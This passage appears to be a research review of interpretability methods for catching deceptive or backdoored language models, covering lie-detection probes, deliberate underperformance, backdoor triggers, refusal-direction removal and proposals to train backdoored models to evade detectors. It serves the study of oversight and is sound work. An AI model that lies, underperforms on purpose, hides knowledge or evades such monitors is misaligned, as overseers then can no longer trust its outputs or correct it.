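| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Training isn't the only reason for the drop. When the researchers prompted an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender, the Apollo probe was still close to chance, so it seems to be bad at detecting this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training did cause its decline.

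A language model that read the private reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. The comparison favours this method, because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The method may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring activations and less into fully decomposing models.

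Probes also transfer unevenly between types of prompted deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 when it underperformed on purpose. Probes trained directly on each of these settings scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in these settings, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for detecting it.

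Yoo and Skapars described the role-playing activations by their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A probe restricted to 8 to 15 of these components nearly matched the directly trained probes, so these few components contained a direction that worked well in the new setting. However, choosing the components required labelled examples from that setting. When a language model instead chose components without those labels, using descriptions of what they encoded, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 for the insider-trading reports but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for deliberate underperformance.

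A deception probe's score can depend more on how closely the test data matches the training data than on whether both involve deception. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the honest and deceptive training examples contained identical answers, and only the instructions differed. The best probe scored 0.992 on a new dataset built the same way, but no probe scored above 0.706 on role-playing examples, where the answers differed.

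More powerful detectors have the same weakness. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether a response was a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability worked on another, but detectors trained on other lies almost never detected deliberate underperformance. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

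A probe in *Rift* (2026) had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 when trained on lies about geography and tested on lies about science or history. But all the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

### A failed probe does not mean the information is gone

A probe can fail because its threshold has become wrong. Suppose three honest responses score 1, 2 and 3, three deceptive ones score 4, 5 and 6, and the threshold is 3.5. If further training adds 3 to every score, the probe flags all six responses as deceptive and its accuracy falls to 50%, but it still ranks every deceptive response above every honest one. Something like this happened in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning that can teach a model to bluff. In one run, an unchanged probe had an accuracy of 50.8% and an AUROC of 0.916, while a refitted probe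 had an accuracy of 97.5%.

A probe can also learn something that happens to match the truth in its training data. Jayabahu gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The secret bit and the answer to give are always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either one. They are opposites with a rival, so a probe that has learned the answer to give will rank the true bits in reverse there.

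In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples. The true bit was therefore still present in the model's activations. But the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

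The ally experiment shows that an AUROC below 0.5 isn't enough to establish that models have learned to conceal information, though that remains possible. This applies to another study Jayabahu cites, in which reinforcement learning lowered the average AUROC of probes outside their training domain to 0.376.

### Refusal as a direction

Yoo and Skapars cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction can control whether a model refuses a request. If r is that direction, with length 1, researchers can remove it from an activation pattern x by calculating

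x′ = x − (x · r)r.

For example, let r be (0.6, 0.8) and x be (2, 1). Then x · r is 2, and x′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r.

A direction is local in that researchers can identify it and remove it, but it can involve every number in a layer. In the example, r involves both numbers. A graph with these two numbers as nodes would show refusal spread over two components, whereas a graph with r as a node would show it in one. *A Path Already Walked* suggests treating the contrast between a single direction and distributed routing as a question about topology. The answer means little unless researchers first decide what the nodes are, because rotating the coordinates can make a distributed behaviour look concentrated without changing the model.

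### How interpretable single neurons are

The argument for whole-network statistics is stronger if individual neurons are unintelligible. Work from 2026 suggests they are much more intelligible than researchers had thought.

Arora and colleagues found that the earlier pessimism came partly from comparisons that used the MLP's output, where the model has already mixed the neurons' activations. Using the activations before mixing gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method of estimating influence, about 200 neurons reproduced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly.

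In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimated that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some jobs that seem unrelated make sense given how the neuron developed during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included.

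An Anthropic study the following month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used a different test that examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron that promotes the word "John" was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts depended on many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

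Interpretable neurons may still be too numerous to study one by one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

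These results are compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, because choosing between "is" and "are" uses much less of the network than predicting text in general. But 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs, so readers would need a summary even if every neuron were perfectly clear. That summary could be a list of the neurons relevant to a particular risk, which would preserve more useful information than a density.

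Neurons are already somewhat useful for supporting safety claims. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of the test models had planted backdoors. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

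### Loops in the graphs of backdoored networks

The main early result for network statistics comes from *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021), by Songzhu Zheng and colleagues, a different group from the one that predicted perplexity from neuron correlations. A trojaned network has a backdoor. For example, an attacker might add a small white mark to some training pictures of the digit 9 and label them 0. The trained network then classifies ordinary 9s correctly but classifies any marked 9 as a 0.

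The researchers gave every pair of neurons, including pairs in distant layers, the distance 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their activations. They then used persistent homology, which records how the graph's shape changes as the distance threshold for connecting neurons rises, so they didn't have to choose one threshold. At a threshold of zero, every neuron is a separate piece unless some are perfectly correlated. As the threshold rises, edges appear, pieces merge, and loops form. A loop ends when triangles of connected neurons fill it in, and its persistence is the range of thresholds over which it exists.

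Suppose neurons A, B, C and D are in successive layers. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.6 and all other pairs have 0.3, so the distances are 0.4 and 0.7. The neurons join in a chain at 0.4, and all the remaining edges appear at once at 0.7, so no loop lasts. If the correlation between A and D is raised to 0.6, creating a shortcut from the early layer to the late one, a loop A–B–C–D–A appears at 0.4. It lasts until the diagonals fill it in at 0.7, so its persistence is 0.3.

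Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean and 70 backdoored networks trained on handwritten digits. The most persistent loop lasted longer in the backdoored networks and often included a shortcut between early and late layers. They suggest that early neurons recognise the trigger mark and are strongly linked to late neurons that change the answer. Pieces of the backdoored networks also merged at smaller distances on average, meaning their neurons were more correlated.

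The researchers then trained a classifier on 12 topological features. It received only clean images with small changes to their pixels, none of which contained the trigger. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 on four sets of networks they had trained themselves. On networks from a public competition, it was 0.87 for one architecture and 0.69 for another.

These results are good evidence that backdoors can detectably change a network's correlations, but the change isn't necessarily global. The longest-lasting loop is calculated from the whole graph, yet in the four-neuron example one changed correlation determines its value. If the shortcut causes the detection, a search for unusually strong correlations between distant layers might work as well.

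The average merging distance is harder to explain this way. A network with 10,001 neurons has 10,000 merges, and changing one edge can alter at most one of them. Since distances range from 0 to 2, ten shortcuts could lower the average by at most 0.002. A larger drop would require changes across much of the network. Even then, the backdoor might not be the cause, because the clean networks had never seen the marked images. Networks trained on marked images with correct labels would be a useful control, because they would learn about the mark without learning the backdoor.

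The topological classifier also did better than one given the correlations directly, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.81 on one set. The topological features contain no information that the correlations lack, but they are easier to compare across networks. Neuron 57 in one network has no particular relationship to neuron 57 in another trained separately, so a classifier that reads individual edges has trouble learning from both. A statistic that ignores the neurons' identities can still be used to compare the two networks. Ignoring identities makes these statistics poor at describing one model, but it may make them useful for screening many models.

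For language models, Niyigaba and colleagues' work on deliberate underperformance is the nearest equivalent. But they found sparser connections within groups of attention heads, so the result is weak evidence for a statistic of the whole graph.

### Where relations could matter more

Some kinds of behaviour could defeat a search for single components. One is self-repair, in which a model compensates for a missing part. Suppose head 1 adds 1 to the score for refusing, and head 2 adds

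max(0, 1 − head 1's contribution).

With both heads working, the total is 1 + 0 = 1. If head 1 is removed, head 2 adds 1 instead of 0, so the total stays at 1. Removing head 2 alone has no effect either, so neither head seems to matter when they are tested one at a time. But removing both lowers the total to 0.

Removing a component associated with a harmful behaviour might not remove the behaviour. *A Path Already Walked* proposes testing such cases with measures of redundancy. If a redundancy score is informative, models with higher scores should keep more of a behaviour after researchers remove the same number of important components. The score would also need to predict how much of the behaviour remains better than the effects of removing pairs of heads do, since those effects measure redundancy directly.

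The fact that a behaviour is spread over many parts of a network is a weaker argument for using graphs than it seems, because a linear probe can combine those parts without information about their connections. Suppose deception shifts the activation of each of 1,000 independent neurons by a tenth of a standard deviation. One neuron would have an AUROC of only 0.53, but a linear probe that adds them all up would have 0.99. This is a reason to use probes instead of single neurons.

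Telling honest answers from deceptive ones can require measuring relations between neurons, because these can change while each neuron's average activation stays the same. For example, two neurons whose activations are always 1 or −1 might have the same sign in honest answers and opposite signs in deceptive ones. If each neuron averages zero in both cases, a linear probe on the two activations can't reliably separate the answers, but their product separates them perfectly. The average correlation across the whole network would barely change. With 1,000 neurons there are 499,500 pairs, so changing one pair's correlation from 1 to −1 lowers the average by only 0.000004. A global statistic would work only if many pairs changed in the same direction.

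Fine-tuning could also change which features influence each other. Suppose one feature activates on dangerous requests and in turn activates another that starts a refusal. After fine-tuning, both features still exist, but the first no longer activates the second. A list of the model's features would look the same, but a graph of causal influence would be missing an edge. If this explanation is right, restoring the connection will restore refusal. Local measurements would still show that the refusal feature was inactive on dangerous requests, but they wouldn't show why it was inactive.

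The safety studies offer some support for both views. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This fits a change in access better than a loss of components. However, examining individual neurons helped them find this, and their work on fine-tuned models suggests that training mostly reuses functions the neurons already had. Neither result required a whole-network statistic.

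### Designing a fair test

A backdoor is a good property to start with because researchers can check it by presenting the trigger. Lies are harder to label. When Hopkins and colleagues used a second model to review their labels for lies, about a quarter of the labels changed.

Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one model from each of ten model families. One copy would learn a harmful response to a secret trigger. The other would learn an ordinary response to the same trigger, using the same number of examples and similar text. Both copies should perform equally well on normal tasks. The researchers would then build graphs for both copies from the same prompts, leaving out the trigger because a real auditor wouldn't know it. Where the graph covers a model's answer, both copies should process the same answer text.

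Taking honest and deceptive examples from the same model prevents a detector from succeeding by recognising the model. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a text-based detector of deliberate underperformance. It caught 89% of underperformance when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. The detector had learned differences between the models' writing.

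The network statistic should be tested against the best local methods, including linear probes and a comparison of each neuron before and after fine-tuning. Probes need honest and deceptive examples from several settings, so that they track the truth rather than the expected answer. They also need a new threshold for each model, set using ordinary text. The comparison should also include simple baselines, such as the number of active features or the model's answer when asked about hidden behaviour. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), asking a censored model to judge its own response detected lies well.

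Researchers should train a classifier on the network statistic from some model families and test it on others. A probe's weights can't be reused across families because the activations have different meanings, so researchers would train a separate probe for each model on general examples of deception. The test would then measure whether the network statistic works on an unfamiliar model without labelled examples from it, which is the main practical advantage it could have.

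The sample size is the number of models, not the number of prompts. A useless statistic that is equally likely to be higher in either copy would be higher in the backdoored copy in all five pairs about 3% of the time. A researcher who tried ten such statistics, all independent, would have a 27% chance of finding at least one that did this. With ten pairs, that chance falls to about 1%. The researchers should therefore choose the statistic, the graph construction and the direction of the expected difference before seeing the results.

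If the statistic improves on the local methods, the researchers should try to reverse the change it detects. They could restore the original influence between components, do the same for an equal number of random connections as a control, and check whether the trigger still produces the harmful response. For a harder test, they could train new backdoored models to evade the detector, which Cooney and colleagues did not do.
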